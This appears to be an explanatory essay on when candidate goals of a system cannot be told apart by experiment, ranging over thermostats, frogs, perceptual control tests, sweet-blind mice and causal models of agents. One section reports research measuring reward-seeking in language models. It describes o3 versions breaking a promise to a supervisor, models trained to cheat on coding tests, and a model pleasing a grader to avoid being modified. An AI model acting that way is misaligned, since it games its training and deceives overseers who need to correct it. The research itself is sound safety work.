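# Candidate Goals That No Feasible Intervention Can Separate

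## What does it mean for two goals to coincide in every reachable environment?

People describe many systems by what they steer towards. A thermostat keeps a room at a certain temperature, a guided torpedo closes on a ship, and a frog catches flies. Such descriptions let an observer predict what the system will do after a disturbance, which a record of its past movements alone would not. But an observer can usually describe the target in more than one way, and sometimes two descriptions agree in every situation anyone can bring about. Watching the system or experimenting on it then gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

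Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several answers equally well. Okasha (2022) concludes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the goal of a process, if it has one, is "heavily underdetermined by the process's actual behavior". The problem arises in control engineering, biology and the philosophy of mind, and most discussions of it use one of two small examples.

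### A thermostat and a frog

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees. Its sensor measures the room's temperature, and a switch runs the boiler whenever the sensor reading is below 20. Most people would say that the thermostat controls the temperature of the room, but the switch receives only the reading, so we could also say that the thermostat keeps its own sensor reading at 20. If someone opens a window in cold weather, the temperature and the reading both fall, the boiler turns on, and both climb back to 20. If someone cooks a large dinner, both rise, and the boiler stays off while they drift back down. As long as the sensor is accurate, the weather, visitors and the dial all change the temperature and the reading together.

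Shining a lamp on the sensor changes this, because it raises the reading to 25 without warming the room. The boiler then stays off and the room gets colder. A system that pursued the room's temperature would start the boiler at this point, but one that pursued the reading would leave it off.

In the other example, a frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, and in its pond all of those things are flies. One observer proposes that the frog's target is a fly. Another proposes "fly, or pellet that looks like a fly". The pond contains no pellets, so both descriptions apply to the same objects there, and everything the frog does in the pond fits both. (Philosophers have often discussed this frog when asking how an inner state comes to represent one thing and not another.) The longer description is a gerrymandered feature, which is a feature that somebody has assembled with "or" clauses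 to match a simpler one in all cases met so far and to differ from it elsewhere. The name comes from the practice of drawing an electoral boundary around chosen voters.

The pairs in the two examples coincide for different reasons. Room temperature and sensor reading are separate physical quantities, and heat flowing from the air into the sensor keeps them equal. An experimenter can separate them by interfering with that causal link. In the other example, the two candidates coincide because the pond contains no pellets, so the pellet clause never applies. No causal link connects flies to pellets, and an experimenter can separate the candidates by throwing some pellets in.

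### Terms and a definition

A candidate goal, or candidate target, is a variable or feature that an observer proposes as the thing a system is steering towards. The observer may be wrong, and the word "candidate" does not imply that goals exist only relative to an observer. Bedau finds that view implausible in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, partly because there are surely undiscovered forms of life whose goals interest nobody.

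An environment is the complete set of circumstances in which the system acts, together with the rules by which they change. For the thermostat, it includes the size of the room, the weather outside, the position of the sensor and the physics of how heat moves between them. An intervention is a deliberate change, from outside the normal course of events, to a variable or to the mechanism that sets it. Shining a lamp on the sensor or rewiring it is an intervention, but a cold night is not. The reachable set is all the situations that a specified party can bring about with the means it has. That party could be someone testing the system, the system itself, or a later successor with better equipment.

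With these terms the central notion takes one sentence. Two targets T1 and T2 are inseparable relative to a set of environments E if T1 = T2 in every situation that any available action produces in any member of E. In symbols, let A stand for the actions open to the party and R(E, A) for the situations that those actions can produce in those environments. The pair is inseparable when

T1(s) = T2(s) for every situation s in R(E, A).

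The pair is separable if the values differ in even one situation in R, and an intervention that produces such a situation is a separating intervention. R includes situations that the party could produce but never has. When an action's outcome depends on chance, R includes every situation the action has some probability of producing. Values are equal if they match on a common scale. If the sensor outputs a voltage, for example, the comparison is between the air temperature and the temperature that the voltage represents.

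Because the definition includes both E and A, calling a pair of goals inseparable requires saying for whom and over which environments. A tenant who can open windows and turn the dial but can't reach the sensor can produce only situations in which the sensor reading and the room temperature agree, so the pair is inseparable for the tenant. The heating engineer can separate the pair by using a lamp and a screwdriver to make the two differ. Similarly, the frog can produce far fewer situations than the biologist on the bank.

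The set of environments a party can reach can also change suddenly. A 1979 article in the computer magazine Byte gives several accurate descriptions of what a man named Chip is doing as he writes a program. Chip then buys an input device and continues the same subroutine by speaking the letters into a microphone. Before the purchase, certain muscle movements and the entry of the letters always occurred together. Now he enters the letters without those movements, so an observer can find out whether his goal was the movements or the letters.

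Adding actions to A or environments to E can enlarge R but never shrink it. The larger set may contain a situation in which a previously inseparable pair of goals differs, and it keeps every difference found in the smaller set. So if the best-equipped laboratory cannot separate two candidate goals, neither can anyone whose reachable set lies inside the laboratory's. But a tenant's failure to separate two candidates is no evidence that an engineer would fail. If two parties' reachable sets overlap but neither contains the other, each may be able to separate pairs that the other cannot.

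Inseparability is also transitive. If T1 equals T2 throughout R, and T2 equals T3 throughout R, then T1 equals T3 throughout R. For any fixed party, the candidates therefore fall into groups whose members agree in every environment the party can reach. The party's behavioural experiments can at most identify the right group.

### Why every target has rivals

Every target belongs to an inseparable pair, provided that at least one conceivable situation lies outside R, the set of reachable situations. Given a target T, we can define a new target T\* that has the same value as T in every situation in R and a different value in at least one situation outside R. T and T\* are different targets, but no available action produces a situation in which they disagree. The argument uses no fact about T, so it works for every target.

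If a target T can take k values and m situations are out of reach, there are k^m ways to assign values to the unreachable situations. One of these is T's own, so T has k^m − 1 rivals. A yes-or-no target with only ten unreachable situations has 1,023 rivals, and a target with infinitely many unreachable situations has infinitely many. For the thermostat, one rival is "keep the room at 20 degrees, or at 5 if the house is on the far side of the Moon". For the frog, the recipe gives "fly, or pellet that looks like a fly" and "fly, or raisin on a thread", as long as nobody can get a pellet or a raisin into the pond.

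Such an easy construction proves only that behaviour inside R is never enough by itself to determine a single target whose values extend beyond R. It gives no reason to suppose that the Moon clause corresponds to anything in the thermostat, and anyone who prefers simple hypotheses, or who knows how thermostats work, will discard it. The sensor reading is harder to dismiss because it is a real quantity inside the device and affects what the device does.

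### Data, reach and possibility

Disputes about goals often confuse three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that two candidates coincide in the data so far, meaning that they have taken the same value on every recorded occasion. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Oxygen supply normally varies with sunlight, so these movements fit "keep the light constant" and "keep the oxygen constant" equally well. An artificial light can vary light independently of oxygen, and Wright held that experiments of this kind identify constant light as the goal and constant oxygen as the biological function that the behaviour serves. (Okasha adds that light is indeed the main cue, but that the plankton probably benefit from something else that varies with it, such as avoiding predators, rather than from constant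 oxygen.) The two candidates coincided in the data collected under natural light, even though an experiment could separate them.

The definition above requires two goals to coincide in every reachable environment, which is a stronger claim than saying they have coincided in every experiment run so far. It also covers the experiments a party could still run, so any further observation the party can make will show the same agreement.

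The strongest kind of coincidence is coincidence in every possible world, which requires the two candidate goals to have the same value in every situation, reachable or not. For example, a machine that picks out flat triangles with three equal sides also picks out flat triangles with three equal angles. No one could ever make a triangle that fits one description but not the other, however good their tools become.

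A stronger claim implies the weaker ones, and mistakes come from inferring a stronger claim from a weaker one. Two candidates may have agreed on every recorded occasion only because nobody has tried the obvious test. Two candidates that nobody has the power to separate may still differ in some possible situation. For example, a law of nature could make two quantities vary together for as long as there are experimenters, even though they would not do so in a world with other laws. The artificial rivals in the previous section are all of this kind, because T\* is built to agree with T in every reachable environment and disagree with it somewhere else.

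### The exchange of 1943 to 1950

The modern argument began with an attempt to define purpose without looking inside the system. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object, living or built, through its input, its output and the relation between them. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this description, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no particular final condition. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, points out that the paper describes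 even negative feedback, the correction of behaviour by its distance from the goal, in terms of observable inputs and outputs.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful. The vagueness shows in one of their examples, an imagined machine that chases a moving light, steering by the direction and intensity of the light that falls on it. Its goal might be the luminous object or a certain pattern of illumination on its own photocell, and the machine takes the same path either way unless someone interferes with the photocell. Their definition favours the luminous object only because its wording requires a correlation with "another object or event", not because of anything observed about the machine.

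Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that behaviour of this kind does not single out a goal. He argued that an observer watching an inanimate thing cannot pick one of the states it reaches as its goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Part of the problem is the word "correlation", which Taylor noted the 1943 paper used once and never defined. He therefore took it in its ordinary sense, in which correlated things merely stand in some mutual relation. A torpedo that hits a ship ends in such a relation to a steel hull, to a source of engine noise and to a patch of sea, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the hull. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, quotes with approval Taylor's remark that a thermostat "controls, and is in turn controlled by, temperature", which is true of both the air's temperature and the sensor's. Tugby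 also traces to Taylor the problem of missing goals, which is that if the thing sought is never found, or does not exist, there is no final condition from which to infer the goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that October, without Bigelow, complaining that Taylor had emphatically objected to nearly everything in the earlier paper. They proposed choosing between possible goals by experiment. As Tugby explains the method, one puts the system in a variety of situations and sees whether its behaviour changes so that it still reaches the supposed goal. If it does, the supposition gains support, and further trials can confirm it. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they described a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs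 and controls replaced the human driver. They also denied that the designer's intention settles the goal, because a weapon might go on killing targets that its designer never meant it to kill. Nahas notes that they even counted the movement of a compass and of a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful.

Their method answers much of the objection. If the man crosses the road and the car swerves after him, the car was not simply heading for a point further along. If the ship moves and the torpedo turns, we can rule out the patch of sea as its goal. The method even helps with some goals that a system fails to reach. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it, so what happens does not show whether he wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Parents who woke up could fill this gap in the data by trying all three. But the method cannot help with an inseparable pair.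 Suppose the man always wears the same coat and nobody can get it off him. The experimenters can send him round corners, over bridges and through crowds, but every trial that supports "the car is following the man" will support "the car is following the coat" equally.

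## How are two candidate goals told apart when a separating test exists?

If someone gets the coat off the man, the experimenters can send the man one way and the coat another, and see which the car follows. Few real tests separate the candidates this clearly, because the two may differ by less than the system's errors, and a change meant for one may also affect the other.

### Which quantity stays steady?

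The most explicit procedure comes from perceptual control theory, a branch of psychology that William T. Powers and his colleagues began to develop in the 1950s. The theory treats an organism as a control system that, like a thermostat, compares what it perceives with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference. To discover an organism's purpose, a researcher has to find the perceived quantity it keeps near the desired value, called the controlled variable. Marken (2009) describes a test for identifying this variable in *You Say You Had a Revolution*.

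The experimenter first states a candidate as a measurable quantity, if possible as a formula. The experimenter then applies a disturbance, meaning an outside influence that would change this quantity if the system did nothing, and measures the quantity. If it changes as much as it would have without the system, the system is not controlling it. If it barely changes because the system's actions cancel the disturbance, the candidate remains possible, and the experimenter tries other disturbances. To compare two candidates, the experimenter needs a disturbance that changes one but not the other, or one that requires a different correction under each.

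Marken's example is a beaver building a dam, which may be trying to silence the noise of running water or to control the water's flow. An experimenter can play the noise through a loudspeaker on dry ground, which raises the noise level without adding any water. A beaver that controls the noise should muffle the loudspeaker, for instance by piling material around it, but one that controls the flow has no reason to. Marken says nobody had run this test systematically, though observations suggest noise is one of the things beavers control.

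The experimenter has to check which quantity stays constant, because systems with different goals can respond to a disturbance in the same way. If someone puts a heater near a thermostat's sensor, the furnace produces less heat, as it should if the thermostat controls temperature. But Marken points out that a system controlling humidity would also turn the furnace down, because warming air lowers its relative humidity.

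Marken (2014), in *Control of Size*, offers a version of the test that anyone can try on a computer. The screen shows a circle and a rectangle whose height keeps changing. The participant moves a mouse to change the rectangle's width, with the instruction to keep its size equal to the circle's. "Size" could mean the rectangle's area, w·h, or its perimeter, 2(w + h). After a minute, the program calculates a stability score for each:

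S = 1 − Vobs/Vexp

Vobs is the variance of the quantity during the trial, and Vexp is the variance it would have had if the participant had not been controlling it. S is 1 for a quantity that the participant holds perfectly steady and near 0 for one that varies as if nobody were controlling it.

We can see how the scores behave by replacing the circle with a square with sides of 6, so the target area is 36 and the target perimeter is 24. In this example, the height takes the values 4, 6 and 9.

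| Height | Width that keeps area at 36 | Resulting perimeter | Width that keeps perimeter at 24 | Resulting area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 36 |
| 9 | 4 | 26 | 3 | 27 |

A participant who controls area perfectly gets an S of 1 for area, but also an S of 0.95 for perimeter, because the perimeter's variance is only 0.9, compared with 16.9 if the participant had left the width at 6. A participant who controls perimeter perfectly gets an S of 0.91 for area. Marken warns that when two candidates are highly correlated, the one the participant is not controlling can still score well. A single high score is therefore weak evidence, and the researcher should look for the candidate with the highest score.

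Larger disturbances make the two goals easier to tell apart. If the height takes the values 2, 6 and 18, the participant who controls area gets an S of only 0.69 for perimeter. Very small disturbances are nearly useless, because at a height of 6.1 the two goals require widths that differ by less than 0.002, far less than the error in anyone's hand movements. So the test needs a reachable situation in which the two goals differ by more than the system's errors. Marken makes the related point that when a person controls a quantity poorly, it is hard to tell what they are controlling. The program also plots width against height, which gives a second clue. Controlling area produces a curve, because the width must be inversely proportional to the height, and controlling perimeter produces a straight line.

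### Distance or angle?

Marken also applied the test to a task in which the participant used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down a computer screen. The cursor had its own vertical track, at a horizontal distance s from the target's. A person doing this task might be controlling the vertical distance between target and cursor, t − c, as most researchers had assumed, or the angle of the line between the two, arctan((t − c)/s).

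Both quantities are zero when the cursor is level with the target, so the two candidate goals are met at the same position. They differ in how large a given error is. A vertical gap of 10 pixels is 10 pixels whatever s is, but the angle it makes falls from 5.7 degrees when s is 100 pixels to 0.6 degrees when s is 980. A person who controls the angle should therefore correct the same gap more weakly as s grows, and so track the target less accurately.

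The participants could not change s, so Marken could not just check whether they cancelled the disturbance. Instead, he compared their performance with that of computer models. Two participants, R.M. and M.T., practised and then completed ten one-minute trials in random order, with one easy and one difficult target movement at each of five values of s from 0 to 980 pixels (about 20 centimetres). Marken measured accuracy by comparing the variance of the gap with that of the target's movement. Two models, one controlling distance and the other controlling angle, then tracked the same targets. He adjusted how strongly and how quickly each model reacted to match the human results as closely as possible.

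Both people became less accurate as s increased, and so did the angle model, but the distance model was about equally accurate at every separation. Averaged over the two participants, the squared correlation between human and model accuracy (R²) was .99 for the angle model and .51 for the distance model. An R² of .99 means only that human and model accuracy changed with s in almost the same pattern. The angle model was much more accurate than either person at every separation, and Marken had to add random noise equal to 3% of its output range to bring it down to their level.

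The distance model could also be repaired. Perhaps people control distance but find small gaps harder to see when the target and cursor are far apart. Marken made the model ignore any gap below a perceptual threshold, which grew with s. With suitable thresholds, the model matched the human accuracy scores as well as the noisy angle model did.

The first test therefore examined distance control together with the assumption that people see a vertical gap equally well at every separation. Anyone who drops that assumption can still hold that people control distance. Marken objected that this repair needed four separately fitted thresholds, with nothing in the model to explain why they should grow, while the angle model needed one noise level for all separations. With four adjustable numbers and only five separations to fit, the repaired model was unlikely to fail.

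Marken separated the models with more detailed data, comparing each model's cursor with the human cursor from moment to moment. The angle model was significantly closer for both participants. With a large threshold, the distance model's cursor stayed a constant distance from the target, but the human cursors and the angle model's cursor wandered around it. This is good evidence for angle control over distance control with that kind of threshold, although it comes from only two people. A defender of distance control could still propose another fault in human eyesight, but would then need to make a prediction that new data could check.

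### Candidates that nobody proposes

*Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) studied how well people can identify a goal just by watching. Participants saw a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen inside one end of a pair of rubber bands knotted together. The person on the left had instructions to keep the knot over a dot. The person on the right moved his pen, which pulled on the knot, and the person on the left moved to compensate. Participants had to say what the person on the left had been trying to do.

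In the first study, none of the 102 participants identified the goal. Many thought the person was drawing something, and one answer was two kangaroos boxing. In a second, online study, 26 of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before (13%) gave the right answer. In the third study, Willett and colleagues told half of the participants to watch the knot and the other half to watch the left-hand pen. Those told to watch the knot reported looking at it much more, but only 5 of 40 identified the goal, compared with 4 of 39 in the other group.

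The video already contained the right test, because the pulls on the knot were disturbances and viewers could see that the knot stayed where it was. Most viewers lacked the right hypothesis, and the test for the controlled variable can only distinguish between candidates that somebody has proposed. When Willett and colleagues suggested the correct answer and showed the video again, most participants in the first two studies rated it as likely.

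Some viewers answered that the person on the left was doing the opposite of the person on the right. The instructions show that this was wrong, but it is barely evident from the video alone, because keeping the knot still required roughly equal and opposite movements. A different pair of bands would separate the two descriptions. If the right-hand band were twice as stiff as the left-hand one, the person on the left would have to move about twice as far to hold the knot in place, while someone just mirroring would move the same distance as before.

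### Sweetness and calories

Sugar is sweet and contains calories, so an animal that seeks it out might be after either. Researchers can separate the two goals using sucralose, an artificial sweetener without calories, and mice that cannot taste sweetness because they lack a gene called *trpm5*. Sugar gives these mice calories without the sweet taste.

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, used both. Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste* describes how the researchers offered ordinary and sweet-blind mice a choice between plain water and water with sucrose, which is table sugar. Within about ten minutes, even the sweet-blind mice preferred the sugar water. The researchers then repeated the test with sucralose. The ordinary mice preferred it to plain water, but the sweet-blind mice never did. A commentary in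 the same issue of the journal, *Tasteless Food Reward* (2008), attributes the sweet-blind mice's preference for sucrose to its calories alone.

Neither simple candidate fits both results. "Mice seek sweetness" fails for the sweet-blind mice that drank sugar water, and "mice seek calories" fails for the ordinary mice that drank sucralose. "Mice seek what is sweet or high in calories" fits both. The frog's "fly, or pellet that looks like a fly" seemed artificial because the pellet clause explained none of the frog's behavior in the pond. Here each clause is needed to explain one of the results, so an "or" in a candidate goal doesn't prove that the candidate is artificial.

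"Sweet or high in calories" is still incomplete, because mice do not value a sweet drink with calories and one without them equally. According to *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, mice preferred sucralose to sucrose only when the experimenters also used light to activate dopamine neurons in the brain's reward system. This activation stood in for the effect that sugar has after an animal swallows it. Sweetness and this later effect both seem to add to a drink's appeal.

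"Calories" turned out to be ambiguous as well. The body breaks sucrose down into two simpler sugars, glucose and fructose, which contain about the same number of calories per gram. *Dietary sugars*, a review, reports a later experiment in which sweet-blind mice, given 24 hours to choose between two bottles, learned to prefer glucose solutions but not fructose solutions. If their goal were calories as such, they should have learned to prefer both. Perhaps their goal is closer to glucose, or to something that glucose does in the body. Researchers could not have noticed the difference using only sucrose, because every dose contains both sugars.

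### Changing a mechanism

A general account of these tests should also cover systems that learn. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives one using causal models, which represent a situation as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The paper pairs each variable with a second one for its mechanism, the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. The test is to change a mechanism and see whether the system changes its decision rule, the rule by which it chooses what to do.

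In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right-hand square 90% of the time and on the left-hand square otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and one that chooses left gets it 30% of the time. So if the mouse regularly chooses right, it may be after the cheese, or it may just like the right-hand square.

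Suppose the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time. Once the mouse has learned this, it should choose left under either goal, because that now usually takes it to the right. This switch would show that the mouse cares where it ends up, or about something that depends on where it ends up, but it would not separate the two candidates. To separate them, the experimenters can move the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will then start going left, while one that likes the right-hand square will keep going right. In both experiments, the new arrangement has to stay in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it.

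Kenton and colleagues also test whether a system values something for its own sake or only as a means. They cut the link between the thing and its consequences, then see whether the system still adapts to changes in how the thing comes about. In the mouse example, this means making the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, then changing the ice. A mouse that wanted to be on the right only for the cheese no longer has a reason to adapt, but one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake still does.

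*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows why this link needs to be cut. The paper scores a candidate goal by how well it predicts what a system does. It proves that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, that variable scores at least as high as the target. The icy mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only through its position, so on this measure, which leaves the link intact, position will always score at least as high as cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that merely correlate with them.

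Kenton and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals of those decisions. One assumption is that the system always responds optimally. Another is that the experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like, which gives them a far larger reachable set than most real experimenters have.

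The result also depends on which variables the experimenters put in the model. If they leave out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing logically independent variables, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. This excludes a model with both "fly" and "fly or pellet" as variables, because every fly is also "a fly or a pellet". The experimenters have to use "fly" and "pellet" instead, and ask what combination of the two the frog values.

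For a thermostat, which candidate goal passes the test depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues note that an existing thermostat would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, so by their definition it is not an agent. Nor does it adapt to the lamp on the sensor, which stops the boiler without changing the thermostat's rule. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because designers who knew about such a change would have built the device differently. Designers who expected lamps would presumably have shielded the sensor to keep the room warm. The candidate that passes is therefore the sensor reading if the system is the device alone, and the room's temperature if the system includes the designers.

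### Changing a belief

If a system acts on beliefs, experimenters can sometimes separate two candidate goals by changing its beliefs instead of the world. For example, they might not need to take the coat off the man if they can convince the driver that he has given it to someone else. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have tried something similar with language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work, and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details.

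Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when an automatic grader scores it highly. They hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way.

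To separate the two goals, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader. They trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented a claim about the grader as true. They did not put the claim in the model's instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve it there, or recognise it as a test and change its behaviour.

The researchers first tried changing one belief at a time, but this failed because changing one belief can also change others. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing certain steps in the programming language Python, to longer for-loops. If it then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like them. In one case, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership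 read that European law favoured list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree, and started using them. Its change in behaviour was therefore consistent with both candidate goals.

Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model two opposite preferences at once. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted list comprehensions and users wanted for-loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking, which they call the grader gap, is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions:

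grader gap = rate(grader wants them, users don't) − rate(users want them, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers did the same for two other choices of coding style. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, between the grader and a fictional European law, and among those other parties.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the gap changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but weaker on some other evaluations.

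Another experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, and then could not complete its work without that tool. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. If it had learned the reverse, the rate was 9%. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so almost all of the change came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty.

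The researchers checked their method on models whose goals they thought they knew. They trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks, but on the other three evaluations the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that copy's training, noting that the original model already favoured the grader and that the training did shift it towards users. They may be right, but this result still supports the method less than a passed check would. Better evidence comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained separately and that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On list comprehensions, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for one of them, compared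 with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points compared with 2.

When the method finds no gap, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may not be a reward-seeker, but the documents may also have failed to change its beliefs, or it may not have recalled them during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the results became reliable. The extra training might also change a model in ways unrelated to the intended belief. Their evidence about reinforcement learning comes from a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks. The method also compares only the parties that the researchers thought to include, so it could miss a model that cares more about some other authority, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

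One pair of candidate goals remains unseparated. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval only so that its developers will not modify it. In both cases it will do what it believes the grader rewards, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Kenton and colleagues cut the link between a means and its consequences, which suggests a way to separate the two. Researchers could teach the model that the grader's approval has no effect on whether its developers modify it, and see whether it still tries to please the grader.

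## When is a separating intervention impossible?

Every test in the previous section required someone to produce a situation in which the candidates differ, such as the noise of running water without the water, or sweetness without calories. Sometimes no one can produce such a situation, because the candidates' definitions or a law of nature rule it out, existing equipment can't create it, the test would be too expensive or harmful, or finding it would take too much computation. A new instrument can remove some of these obstacles, but others are permanent.

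### Candidates linked by definition

The simplest definitional link is a change of units. Saremi (2020), in *A Critique on the Interventional Detection of Causal Relationships*, gives the example of a star's temperature in kelvin and in degrees Celsius, and argues that relations we know before doing any experiment are not causal. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees Celsius also keeps it at 293.15 kelvin, so no equipment could separate the two goals, just as none could separate equal-sided from equal-angled triangles.

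Other definitions rule out some combinations of values and allow the rest. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward uses the philosopher David Lewis's example of saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly to explain when two variables are distinct enough for one to cause the other. His condition, independent fixability, requires that separate interventions could set the variables at the same time to any values they can take individually. The combinations must be possible given logic, mathematics and the meanings of the terms, even if causal laws rule them out. The variables in Lewis's example fail this condition because saying "hello" loudly without saying "hello" is a contradiction, although saying it quietly is possible.

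A pair can fail independent fixability and still be separable. Independent fixability requires every combination of values to be possible, while separation requires only one combination in which the values differ. For example, "fly" and "fly or pellet" are not independently fixable, because every fly also fits the second description, but a pellet separates them because it fits only the second. A definition makes a pair inseparable only if it rules out every combination in which the values differ, as it does for Celsius and kelvin.

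Two goals can sometimes be separated even when they are mathematically linked. Friend (2021) uses position and velocity as a problem case for theories that analyse causes in terms of interventions, because velocity is the rate at which position changes. A robot that stays at the 5-metre mark also keeps its velocity at zero, so its goal might be to be at that mark or only to be still. If someone pushes it to the 7-metre mark, it will go back if its goal is to be at 5 metres, and stay at 7 metres if its goal is only to be still.

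Testing for a goal can also be easier than testing for a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a variable whose possible values are lizard, kitten and raven. We have no coherent idea of what changing a raven into a kitten would be, so on some theories being a raven cannot cause anything. But we can test whether a dog barks at ravens or at black animals by taking the raven away and showing the dog a black kitten, without transforming either animal.

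### Setting a total

Definitions cause a subtler problem when a candidate is a total. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. Unknown to them, there are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, and the researchers have measured only the total. Spirtes and Scheines give each kind two possible levels, with these invented risks:

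| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the patient's risk of heart disease is 10% if the doctor does it with high HDL and 80% if with high LDL. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 48%. So two doctors could follow the same instruction, and one would greatly reduce the risk while the other greatly increased it.

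Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the manipulated variable, such as total cholesterol, does not determine the values of the underlying causes. A randomised trial does not solve the problem, because it gives the result only for the drug or diet the researchers used, and the data do not show whether another way of reaching the same total would have given a different result. Spirtes and Scheines suggest it would be better to report the whole range of possible effects or to say "can't tell".

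In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and a medium total gives a 30% risk however the doctor produces it. Setting the total now has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease that depends on HDL alone. Dong (2022) concludes more generally in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect one wants to study.

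The same ambiguity can mislead people who are trying to identify a goal. Imagine an implanted device that regulates cholesterol, and two laboratories that want to know whether it controls the total. Both raise the total by 20 units, the first by adding LDL and the second by adding HDL. The device brings the level back down in the first laboratory and does nothing in the second. If the device controls LDL, the first laboratory will wrongly conclude that it controls the total, and the second will conclude that it does not. A laboratory could separate the candidates directly by raising LDL by 20 units and lowering HDL by 20. This leaves the total unchanged, so only a device that controls LDL would react.

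No laboratory can change total cholesterol while holding both LDL and HDL fixed. Woodward (2022) argues in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* that we should not demand this kind of intervention. Changing a higher-level variable, such as a total, also changes its parts, so if we required the parts to stay the same, we would have to conclude that totals never cause anything.

Researchers may not know that one of their variables is a mixture. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that such variables can also lead standard causal search methods to wrong conclusions. It proposes detecting mixtures by separating the data into statistically independent components.

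### Laws, equipment, cost and ethics

Some pairs of goals have different definitions but coincide because of a law of nature. For example, a machine that sorts metal blocks by mass could be sorting by gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on a block, or by inertial mass, which determines how hard the block is to accelerate. A block with more of one than the other is logically possible. But every experiment so far has found the two in the same proportion in all materials, so nobody can give the machine a block that would show which one it sorts by.

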